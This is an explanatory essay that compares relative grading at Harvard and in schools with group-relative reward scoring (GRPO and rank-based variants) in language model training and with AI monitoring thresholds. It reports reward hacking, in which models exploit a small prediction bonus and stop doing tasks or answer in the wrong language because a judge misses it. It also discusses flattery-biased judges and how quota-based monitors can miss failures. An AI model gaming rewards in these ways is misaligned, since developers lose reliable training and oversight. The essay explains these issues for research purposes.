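A second vote, by 498 to 157, replaced grade averages with average percentile rank for Harvard's internal honours and prizes. Grade averages had become nearly useless for this purpose. In spring 2021, 29 students shared a prize meant for the one graduate with the highest average.

If a course has n students and r is a student's position counted from the bottom, the percentile rank is

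$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

Students with the same grade share the average of their positions. In a class of 100 with 20 A's and 80 A-minuses, the students with an A-minus occupy positions 1 to 80 from the bottom, which average 40.5, so each has a percentile rank of about 40%. If the instructor gives 70 A's and 30 A-minuses, the rank for an A-minus falls to about 15%. Instructors can also submit numerical scores, which separate students with the same letter grade.

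Using percentile rank also makes small classes less attractive as a source of easy A's. In a seminar of 10 with 6 A's and 4 A-minuses, an A-minus earns a percentile rank of only 17%. The committee thinks this usefully offsets the extra four A's.

The average percentile rank in every course is 50%, which removes differences in severity between instructors. But a student who takes courses with strong classmates will rank lower than one who avoids them. Harvard College tested whether the change would consistently favour students in some fields and found no such trend. It couldn't determine which ranking was fairer, because there is no independent measure of who deserved the honours.

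### How many excellent students are in a class?

A student can be in the top fifth of a class without being in the top fifth of a college, and in a small class the difference matters. Suppose 20% of all work is excellent and students end up in classes at random. The probability that a class of N contains exactly m excellent pieces of work is

$$P(m)=\binom{N}{m}\,0.2^{m}\,0.8^{N-m}$$

A class of ten should have two excellent students on average, but it has exactly two only about 30% of the time, fewer than two about 38% of the time, and more than two about 32% of the time. If the instructor must give exactly two A's, then even with a perfect ranking, on average about a quarter of the A's go to work that isn't excellent, and about a quarter of the excellent work gets no A. A cap of two is a little better, because the instructor of a weak class can give fewer A's, but it still allows too few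 A's in about 32% of classes.

Chance matters much less in a large group. With 1,000 pieces of work, the expected number of excellent ones is 200 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1000\times0.2\times0.8}\approx12.6$$

The number of pieces of work that deserve an A is within 13 of 200 about 70% of the time and within 25 about 95% of the time. If the instructor gives exactly 200 A's, only about 2.5% of them go to work that doesn't deserve one.

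But a large group doesn't protect against a real change in quality. If the share of excellent work rises from 20% to 30%, a group of 1,000 will have about 300 excellent pieces. A rule that allows 200 A's will deny an A to about 100 of them every time.

### Schwartz's objection

In *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) accepted Harvard's 20% standard but objected to the extra four A's. He calculated that in classes of 12 or fewer students, where 77% of grades were A's, the committee's rule would still allow 71%. In larger classes the share would have to fall from 61% to 27%. A's would remain least informative in the advanced courses that graduate schools mainly look at, because those courses are usually small. Students might also choose small courses that don't interest them for the easier A's.

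Schwartz proposed to allow just enough extra A's to cover good luck in the draw of students. The standard deviation of the number of excellent students in a class of N is 0.4√N. For a cap to be high enough 95% of the time, it should be about 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which gives 0.2N + 0.66√N. Since this approximation is a little too generous for small classes, Schwartz reduced the second number to 0.6:

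$$\text{cap}=0.2N+0.6\sqrt{N}\quad\text{(rounded up)}$$

The table compares the two caps. "Too low" means that a randomly drawn class has more excellent students than the cap allows.

| Class size | Harvard's cap | Chance it is too low | Schwartz's cap | Chance it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 3 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.1% | 4 | 3.3% |
| 25 | 9 | 1.7% | 8 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 24 | 13% | 26 | 6% |

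Harvard's rule allows small classes far more A's than chance variation between classes requires, while large classes are more likely to run out of A's. Schwartz's rule would allow at most 51% A's in the smaller classes and 28% in the larger ones. Across the college, the two rules allow almost the same share of A's, 32% under Harvard's and 31% under Schwartz's.

The calculation depends on students being a random draw, and the committee thinks they aren't, because small courses attract advanced and motivated people. Schwartz replies that every student specializes in something and takes advanced courses in it, so a student in an advanced seminar should be compared with others doing advanced work. They disagree about which students to compare, and no formula can settle that.

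Classmates can also raise each other's work by studying together, or all benefit from one exceptional teacher, which makes a class with many excellent students less rare than the formula implies. Schwartz concedes this but cites past grading. The observed shares of A's in small and large classes fit a rule of the form pN + k, and over ten years k stayed between about 1.5 and 2 while p rose from 39% to 59%. An allowance of four is well outside that range. But instructors were inflating these grades, so the grades are weak evidence of what small classes deserve.

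Another worry is that instructors may treat a cap as a target. About 60% of Harvard's courses already comply with the new limit, and Schwartz expects some of their instructors to start giving as many A's as they are allowed. Wellesley's experience is mildly reassuring, because grades in departments below its cap did not rise towards it in the first four years, although a separate change to pass/fail deadlines probably held those grades down.

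The faculty adopted the committee's 20 percent plus four rule, which is now in the faculty handbook (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *The Grading System*).

### Stronger classmates, lower grades

Teachers may grade partly on a curve even when no rule requires it. Schools in Catalonia are supposed to grade students on their own performance. Calsamiglia and Loviglio (2019), in *Grading on a curve*, compared teachers' grades there with scores on tests that outside examiners wrote and marked. They found that students with stronger classmates got lower grades from their teachers than equally able students with weaker classmates.

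Apart from chance and other biases, they write a teacher's grade as

$$\text{grade}=H-\xi\,\bar H$$

where H is what the student knows, H̄ is the class average and ξ is the extent to which the teacher grades on a curve. If ξ is 0, only the student's own knowledge counts, and if ξ is 1, only the distance from the class average counts. Suppose a student is 1 point above the regional average and ξ is 0.5. In a class that is itself 0.5 points above average, the student's grade is 0.75. In an average class it is 1. Teachers need not do this knowingly, since they may simply set harder tests for a stronger class.

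Students are not assigned to schools at random, so Calsamiglia and Loviglio compared classes within the same school. Their evidence is stronger for primary schools, which spread similar students evenly across classes, than for secondary schools, where they couldn't rule out that students were sorted into classes. Piopiunik and Schlotter (2012), in *Identifying the Incidence of "Grading on a Curve"*, found a similar pattern among German fourth-graders by comparing each student's reading and mathematics results.

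The effect can change who gets a place at a selective school or university. When Calsamiglia and Loviglio selected the top 25% of students by teachers' grades and again by outside tests, more than 30% of those selected by one method were not selected by the other. About a third of that difference came from unexplained variation in the two measures, and most of the rest came from curving and differences in schools' grading policies. Some families may have noticed the effect and chosen schools accordingly. Teachers' grades count towards university admission only from high school on, and 75% of students who changed schools at that point after attending a private or semi-private middle school moved to one with weaker classmates. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

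These results make the distinction between absolute and relative scoring less clear. Even without a cap, a teacher who adjusts their grading standard to each class will understate any improvement the whole class shares. An explicit curve applies the same adjustment in full and makes it visible.

### Effort and sabotage

Supporters of relative grading hope that competition will make students work harder. Czibor, Onderstal and colleagues tested this in a large course at a Dutch university (*Does relative grading help male students?*, 2020). They randomly divided students into two groups that took the same exams. They graded one group's midterm on a curve and the other's against a fixed standard, then swapped the methods for the final exam. The curve made little difference to preparation or results except among marginal students, although the researchers had expected it to motivate men in particular.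 They suggest that most students in the course cared about passing and not much about the grade beyond that. The effect could be larger at a college where students compete for honours.

Some curves may reduce effort. *Grade Inflation and Stunted Effort in a Curved Economics Course* (Garivaltis, 2021) models a professor who adds the same number of points to every exam whenever the class average falls below a target. If every student scores ten points lower, the professor gives all ten back. The free points also make each additional earned point less valuable to a student who would rather have the time off. In one version of the model with a very large class, all students take 14% more leisure. The paper has no data on how students behaved, and its result applies to curves that guarantee a minimum average, which a cap like Wellesley's does not.

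Forced differences have had a clearer effect at work, where a rating can determine pay. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers, who then received bonuses based on the ratings. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to give their workers different ratings. Workers were about 6% to 12% more productive under the forced ratings, probably because a supervisor who rates everyone highly leaves little reward for extra effort. The benefit was less clear among people who had first worked under unrestricted ratings.

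When workers could sabotage one another, forced ratings lowered performance instead of raising it. If only some workers can get a top rating, damaging a colleague's work helps as much as improving one's own. The Princeton students who wouldn't explain material to their friends were doing a milder version of this.

Harvard's committee notes that few students think they would sabotage a classmate for an A. Richard Thomas, a classicist who opposed the cap, told Harvard Magazine that it would probably breed "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, which depend on students learning together. Students should be most tempted to withhold help in small classes, because a classmate they help in a class of ten can easily take their A, while in a class of 1,000 this is very unlikely. Schwartz's statistics leave out this argument for the four extra A's. In a class of five, Harvard's rule allows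 everyone to get an A, so no one can lose an A by helping a classmate.

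## Fixed-distribution scoring in training

A common way of training language models already resembles grading on a curve. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The same model writes all the answers, often 8 or 16 per prompt.

### How GRPO works

For each prompt, training goes through four steps:

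1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. A reward model, an AI judge or an automatic checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. This gives each answer's group-relative advantage.
4. An algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. It also limits the size of each change.

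Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

where r is the reward and r̄ the group's average. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

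Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the judge becomes more lenient and adds 0.1 to every reward, the average also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce the same four advantages too, because their standard deviation is 20 times smaller. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation so that they never divide by zero.)

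GRPO fixes the average advantage at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 in every group whose rewards differ, but it isn't quite a forced curve because the rest of the distribution can vary. If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If three are correct, they get 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73.

Using ranks fixes the whole distribution. In the method of Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, the best answer always gets an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, with the rest evenly spaced between them. If ρ is an answer's rank, counted from the best, then

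$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

The table compares the two methods with a simpler one that only subtracts the average.

| Rewards | Average subtracted | GRPO | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | −0.61, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | −1.73, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
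| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Depends on how the program handles ties |

In the third row, GRPO treats the three good answers almost alike, while ranking gives the gap between 0.90 and 0.91 as much weight as the gap between 0.10 and 0.90. But one wildly wrong reward can't distort a ranking much.

### Leniency, compression and favoritism

Uniform leniency does no harm in GRPO, as in pairwise comparison. A developer could even switch to a stricter judge during training if the new judge took the same number of points off every answer.

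Compression is more troublesome because it isn't visible in the advantages. As the second row of the table shows, they look fine even when the judge uses only a small part of its scale. A developer has to look at the raw rewards to notice the problem.

As in pairwise comparison, a judge's bias toward length or flattery doesn't cancel. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the second answer in the example because it flatters the user. The rewards become 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the advantages become −1.59, 1.03, −0.09 and 0.65. The second-worst answer is now reinforced most strongly. The bonus would cancel if all four answers were equally flattering, but that would mean the model already flatters users routinely.

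Finally, relative scoring favors the best answers in a group even when every answer is bad. Rewards of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 give the same advantages as before, so training makes the two least bad answers more likely. This is often reasonable, because a model that can't yet solve a problem has only bad answers to improve from. But if all four answers give dangerous medical advice, a developer would want to discourage all of them, and a relative score can't do that.

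### Tests of rank-based rewards

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their scores may show which of two answers is better more reliably than how much better it is. Choi and colleagues therefore argue for using only the ranks of the answers and discarding the size of the differences. They trained two versions of Qwen3 models at each of three sizes, one with GRPO and one with ranks, and had GPT-5 choose between the two versions' answers. At the largest size, the version trained on ranks won 52% to 61% of comparisons when summarizing posts and 46% to 59% in chat, depending on the training step and the randomness of the output.

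The rank method also reached GRPO's best reward in about half as many steps. At that point it won only 50% to 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO model, so it seems to have reached about the same quality sooner. The researchers acknowledge that ranks produce larger updates, which could explain the speed. In groups of eight, the squared advantages average 1.71 with ranks and 1 with GRPO. A comparison with GRPO at a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking itself.

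*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two other ways of using ranks. In the first, an answer's reward depends only on its rank, falling in equal steps from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. The second, for problems with checkable answers, keeps a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then adds up to 0.1 for a good rank. In both, a reward model reads four answers together and ranks them.

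The researchers trained two models on mathematics and logic. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests and two logic tests, in percent.

| Method | Mathematics, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B model | Mathematics, 8B model | Logic, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Dr. GRPO (no division by the standard deviation) | 53.7 | 11.7 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
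| DAPO (discards groups with equal rewards) | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| Ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| Correctness plus ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

Adding ranks to correctness worked best in three of the four columns and nearly best in the fourth. Ranks alone beat GRPO in all four but did no better than DAPO on the larger model. Dr. GRPO and DAPO also differ from GRPO in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

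For writing, where no checker can determine which answer is right, Niu and colleagues converted the scores of two existing reward models to ranks. This raised the trained model's overall score on a writing test from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. The score was 81.3 with the new ranking reward model. Most of that improvement therefore came from using a different judge with different training data rather than from the conversion to ranks.

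Ranking didn't remove reward models' tendency to favor long answers either, so Niu and colleagues re-sorted the correct answers by approximate length, with shorter ones first, and used the reward model's order only among answers of similar length. Without this rule, accuracy was almost the same (47.2% against 47.1%), but the answers were about 5% longer.

### Judges that see the whole group

A judge can also score all the answers in a group together. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro put pairs in the right order 56% of the time on average when it scored each translation separately, and 70% when it saw the whole group. Random scores would achieve 40%, because the test counts ties. The improvement was largest on a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where accuracy rose from 51% to 89%. The judge's task on that set was to tell an expert's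 translation from a weak model's, so a careful comparison can expose errors that sound plausible in isolation.

Scoring translations together also reduced compression. Across seven sets, Gemini gave its highest possible score to 28–64% of translations when it scored them separately and 22–40% when it scored them together. For the judge DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

The researchers then trained a smaller judge of this kind, called GRRM, and used it to train a translation model. On translations from English into seven other languages, the average score given by an AI judge rose from 65.7 to 83.9 after this training. When they instead trained the model with a similar judge that scored each translation separately, the average fell to 8.2, because the model learned to answer in English whatever the target language and the training judge did not penalize this.

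Separate scoring doesn't always fail so badly. BLEURT, an older program that compares each translation with a human one, raised the score to 82.0, only slightly less than GRRM did. GRRM's lead was larger on the idioms and slang, at about three to four points.

GRRM can still give a high score to the best translation in a poor group, so the researchers suggest adding an absolute quality requirement. That would work much like Niu and colleagues' combination of correctness and ranks. An absolute score determines whether an answer is acceptable, and a relative score distinguishes among answers with the same result.

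### What the division does to small differences

A small relative bonus added to an absolute score can become large when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct and get rank bonuses of 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0 under Niu and colleagues' formula. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35. Training then discourages the last answer as strongly as the worst answer in the first example, even though it is correct. Niu and colleagues therefore limit the size of a correct answer's negative advantage to 0.001.

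*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how destructive this effect can be. Wang trained models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. A model got 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing, plus an extra reward when it became better at predicting what it would observe next. The extra reward could change the total for a game by at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for completing a task.

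In a group where every attempt fails, however, the small reward may be the only difference. If s is an attempt's prediction score and λ the weight that the developer gives it, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The weight λ cancels, so making the extra reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect until the reward is so small that other differences dominate. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and each time the model's success rate ended at 1% or less. The models had moved to situations where nothing surprising happened and their predictions were perfect, but they no longer did the tasks. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of a model trained without the extra reward.

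The model could learn to exploit the extra reward in this experiment. Wang concluded from a control with random noise that variation within groups isn't enough to cause a collapse. Judge noise is therefore less likely to steer a model towards one particular bad habit, but it still makes training less efficient. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 have 1/400 of the variance of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the minimum noise is 400 times higher.

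### Scaling by the batch

One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, using models that recommend films, books and music. Their data came from Reddit, where several people may reply to one request and suggest different titles. A natural reward for a title the model suggests is the share of those people who named it.

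Suppose 40 people replied and the model writes eight lists. At one position, one list has a title that one person named, and the other seven have titles that no one named. The first list gets a reward of 0.025, the others get 0, and GRPO gives the first list an advantage of 2.65. If all 40 people had named the title, the reward would be 1, but the advantage would still be 2.65. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, instead of the spread of these eight rewards, would restore the difference between the two cases because both rewards would have nearly the same divisor.

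Li and colleagues call this a worst case and don't conclude that batch-level scaling is always better. With their smallest model, dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave better results. They instead changed the reward so that a single vote counts in full. A title gets 1 if anyone in the thread named it and 0 otherwise. With these rewards and groups of eight, any group whose rewards differ has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can't magnify differences in one group much more than in another.

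Their study also shows that scores can be unreliable even when the same judge scores every answer in a group. The earlier method scored all eight lists against the suggestions of one person from the thread, chosen at random. That choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. By combining everyone's suggestions, the new method needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the results the earlier method reached after 2,000 steps.

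### Overconfident forecasts

The division can also change what a model learns when the size of a reward matters. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to estimate the probability of future events. They reward the models using the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. A model gets the best Brier score on average by reporting its actual probability estimate.

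Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's forecasts in a group vary slightly around 70%. If the event happens, the forecasts just above 70% score a little better than those just below. If it doesn't, they score worse, by more than twice as much, because all the forecasts are further from the outcome. Without the division, the larger but rarer loss exactly balances the smaller but more frequent gain, and the forecasts stay around 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since the gain comes 70% of the time, training pushes the forecasts up.

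With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the division can make forecasts too confident, too cautious or wrong in some other way. In their experiments, it worsened the forecasts' probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Ye and colleagues instead subtract the group's average without dividing.

### Reasons to keep the division

When rewards are simply right or wrong, dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, has the useful side effect of giving more weight to very hard and very easy problems. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is then proportional to σ. Without the division, it is proportional to σ². If four of eight answers are correct, σ is 0.5, and if only one is correct, σ is 0.33. The division therefore gives a group with one correct answer 66% as much influence as an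 evenly split group, up from 44% without it. In the researchers' simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while the version without the division stalled on them.

The choice may matter little in a short training run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on school mathematics with a model of about one billion parameters. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Two runs that omitted both the division and an adjustment for answer length reached 52.9% and 54.4%. Those gaps are about as large as the gap between two runs of the same method, though they could grow in longer training.

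The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is strongest when rewards are fractional and noisy, or when a small extra reward can become the only difference in a group. AI judges often give fractional, noisy scores. A program that marks mathematics answers right or wrong doesn't, so GRPO's good results in mathematics aren't strong evidence that the division suits essays or advice.

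### When every answer gets the same reward

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers has no differences with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight answers to a problem get the same score is less than 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, 43% if it solves it 90% of the time and 66% if it solves it 95% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would teach the model nothing. This share can grow as the model improves. Late in one of Niu and colleagues' training runs, fewer than 40% of groups still had any differences in score.

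When the answers in a group are equally good and get the same reward, GRPO doesn't rank some above others, as a forced curve would. But score compression can also make the rewards equal when the answers differ in quality, so a developer can't tell from the advantages whether the model has mastered the problem or the judge has missed real differences.

DAPO discards groups with equal rewards and tries other prompts. This saves effort when the model has mastered a problem, but it discards useful answers when the rewards are equal only because the judge missed real differences. A finer or better-informed reward can then help. When Li and colleagues combined the suggestions of everyone in a thread, the share of comparisons with no differences fell from 55% to 12%. Larger groups also help with hard problems, but they require the model to generate many more answers. According to Bay and Yearick,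 a group of 11 answers gives 95% of the learning signal of a very large group if the model solves the problem half the time. If the model solves it 5% of the time, the group needs 69 answers to reach the same level.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve models further by training on problems they can already solve. Two sizes of Qwen3 were trained on mathematics problems that the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The table shows some of the results, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

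| Method | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| More random answers | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| A reward model's score added to correctness | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| A bonus for unusual reasoning | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Three imaginary answers with a reward of zero | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The best method was to ask the model for two deliberately wrong solutions and group them with six ordinary ones. Correct answers then score higher than others in the group, so the model can learn from the contrast between good and bad reasoning.

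Adding three imaginary zeros to eight correct answers also gives every correct answer a positive advantage, of about 0.61. But the zeros have no text attached, so the model can't learn what to avoid and only becomes more likely to repeat all its own answers. The method helped the smaller model but left the larger one well below GRPO. The bonus for unusual reasoning did worse than GRPO with both models, so creating differences within a group isn't enough unless they reflect something worth learning.

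### Hard problems and biased averages

A small group also gives an imprecise estimate of how good an answer is. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. A correct answer then beats the expected reward by 0.9. But in any group of eight with a correct answer, the average reward is at least 0.125, so the calculated advantage is at most 0.875.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, group-relative scoring systematically gives too little credit to correct answers on hard problems and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. The paper's remedy keeps a running estimate of the model's ability from earlier batches, then gives more weight to problems that are hard for a model at that level and less to easy ones. Adding it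 to GRPO and similar methods improved results on five mathematics tests.

The bias may be less serious than it sounds. It appears only after leaving out the groups with no differences, and the researchers acknowledge that the group average is unbiased across all groups. In the example, a correct answer gets an average advantage of about 0.79 instead of 0.9, a shortfall of one eighth. The shortfall is also about one eighth for a problem that the model solves half the time, so a slightly higher learning rate would make up for both. The remedy may therefore work mainly because hard problems deserve more attention, whether or not the group average is biased.

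### When answers compete

In ordinary GRPO, each answer's reward is calculated independently of the other answers, which matter only through the group's average, which is subtracted from that reward. Some developers also reward variety, so that a model doesn't give everyone the same reply. Each answer's reward then depends on how much it differs from the others, and subtracting the average can undo the incentive for variety.

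Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, give an example with two answers that each score 0.8 for quality. A bonus for variety raises both rewards to 2.4 if the answers differ; otherwise both stay at 0.8. In either case each reward equals the group's average, so both advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect on training.

In larger groups, GRPO keeps part of the bonus. For bonuses that depend on comparing pairs of answers, that part is one third of the intended weight with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and it is always less than half. An answer that makes the others more valuable raises the group's average, which lowers its own advantage, so training favors answers that do well at the others' expense. The students at Princeton who wouldn't explain material to their friends faced the same incentive, though unlike the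 answers, they could choose whether to compete.

Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, aiming for a model's answers to match the range of opinions in a given country. After training with GRPO on two answers per question, the model gave the majority's answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When the researchers instead credited each answer with the change it made to the group's average reward, a method they call Team-GRPO, the error fell to 0.08. For some bonuses, a developer can get the same result by increasing the bonus, but this never works with two answers.

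In a ranking, one answer can move up only if another moves down. That is fine when the developer wants better individual answers, because an answer moves up by being better than the others. But like Harvard's percentile ranks, the ranks in a group always have the same average, so Choi and colleagues had to measure progress using the original reward scores and GPT-5's choices. Both depend on evaluators that can drift.

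## Fixed-distribution scoring in monitoring and release decisions

Training often requires knowing only which of several answers is better, but oversight also requires knowing whether a model's behavior is good enough. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 tasks a month and its developer's staff have time to read 20 transcripts, the full records of what the system did. Choosing which 20 to read is a relative judgment, because it depends on how the transcripts compare with one another, but deciding whether the system should stay in use is an absolute one. There would still be a worst 20 if all 1,000 transcripts were harmless, and if 300 were dangerous, dealing with the worst 20 would leave 280. Harvard's committee drew a similar contrast when it called mastery absolute and distinction relative.

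### Choosing transcripts to read

Relative scoring works well for choosing which transcripts to read. Suppose an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very worrying), and staff read everything that scores at least 8. In January that means 20 transcripts. If the judge then becomes a point more lenient, only transcripts that would have scored 9 or 10 still qualify, which may leave just 5. If it becomes a point stricter, 90 may qualify, far more than the staff can read. Reading the 20 highest-scoring transcripts avoids both problems, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. As in training, though, ranking doesn't help if a new judge weighs faults differently from the old one.

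Comparing transcripts directly can also separate items that a judge would otherwise give similar scores. If 300 transcripts all get a 7, the scores offer no basis for choosing among them. Asking the judge which of two transcripts is more worrying might provide one, and the results can be spread across the whole scale.

### Good order, badly placed scores

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested relative scoring on an absolute decision, whether a paper is good enough to accept. They chose 232 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, to cover the range from very weak to excellent. A paper counted as acceptable if its human reviewers gave it an average of at least 6 out of 10. The AI judge, GPT-4o mini, read only titles and abstracts. In one method, direct rating, it scored each paper separately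 from 1 to 10. In another, it picked the better of two papers, and the researchers turned 1,160 such choices into Elo ratings.

Elo ratings come from chess. Every paper starts with the same rating, and each comparison moves two ratings. If R is a paper's rating, the expected result for paper A against paper B is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and A's rating then changes by

$$K(S_A-E_A)$$

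where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the steps, and Huang and Zhou used 32. When two papers have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A paper that leads by 200 points has a 76% chance of winning, so it gains only 8 points if it wins and drops 24 if it loses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that this is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, on a different scale. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

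The researchers used the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well each method separated good papers from bad ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains the AUC for a similar test as the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable paper scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.

Direct rating and Elo had nearly the same AUC, at 0.682 and 0.672. But when the researchers accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, direct rating matched the human verdict on only 42.2% of papers, compared with 64.2% for Elo. Rejecting every paper would have matched the human verdict on 60.3%.

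The direct ratings ranked the papers in a reasonable order but were far too high. They averaged 2.13 points above the human scores, and 97% fell between 6 and 8. One paper got a 7 although all three of its human reviewers had given it a 1. At a threshold of 6, direct rating therefore rejected only 4.3% of the unacceptable papers, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

Part of Elo's success came from how its ratings were rescaled. Elo ratings have no natural pass mark, so Huang and Zhou converted them to a scale on which the lowest rating became 1 and the highest 10. This pulls the average towards the middle of the scale regardless of the papers' quality, and 6 happened to be a sensible threshold there.

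The researchers then gave each method its own threshold, using a much larger set of 8,655 ICLR papers that had not been withdrawn. Human reviewers had scored 59.5% of these below 6, so the researchers set each method's threshold at the score where it would reject about that share.

| Method | Accuracy with a threshold of 6 | Accuracy with its own threshold | Kappa with a threshold of 6 | Kappa with its own threshold |
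|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 40.8% | 57.7% | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo | 55.3% | 55.6% | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| Rejecting every paper | 59.5% | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With its own threshold, direct rating did better than Elo and needed 3 model calls per paper instead of 12.5. Neither method was more accurate than rejecting every paper, and Huang and Zhou advise against letting any of the methods accept or reject papers without human oversight. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a stronger judge would probably rank the papers better, but it could still give scores that are too high or too low.

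Averaging repeated ratings doesn't solve that problem. When Huang and Zhou averaged five direct ratings for each of the original 232 papers, the correlation with human rankings rose from 0.40 to 0.48, higher than Elo's 0.41. But kappa at a threshold of 6 stayed at about 0.05, because the scores were still too high.

Direct rating was weak at picking out the very best papers because it gave the 232 papers only five different scores, and 87 papers shared the highest. Anyone who wanted the top 20 would have needed another way to choose among those 87. Elo gives almost every paper a different rating, though small differences may mean little. On the large set, ratings based on 15 comparisons per paper correlated at only 0.81 with ratings based on 25, so part of the order depended on which pairs the judge saw. Comparison also doesn't always spread scores out. With another judge, GPT-oss-120B, 75%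 of the papers ended up within one point of each other.

Choosing a threshold that rejects 59.5% of papers is a form of fixed-distribution scoring. It worked reasonably well because the researchers already knew the correct share. Someone monitoring an AI system usually doesn't know the correct share, and it can change.

### A quota for serious failures

Suppose a monitor must label exactly 2% of 1,000 transcripts a month as serious failures. The system produces 10 serious failures in March and 40 in June. The monitor ranks the transcripts perfectly in both months.

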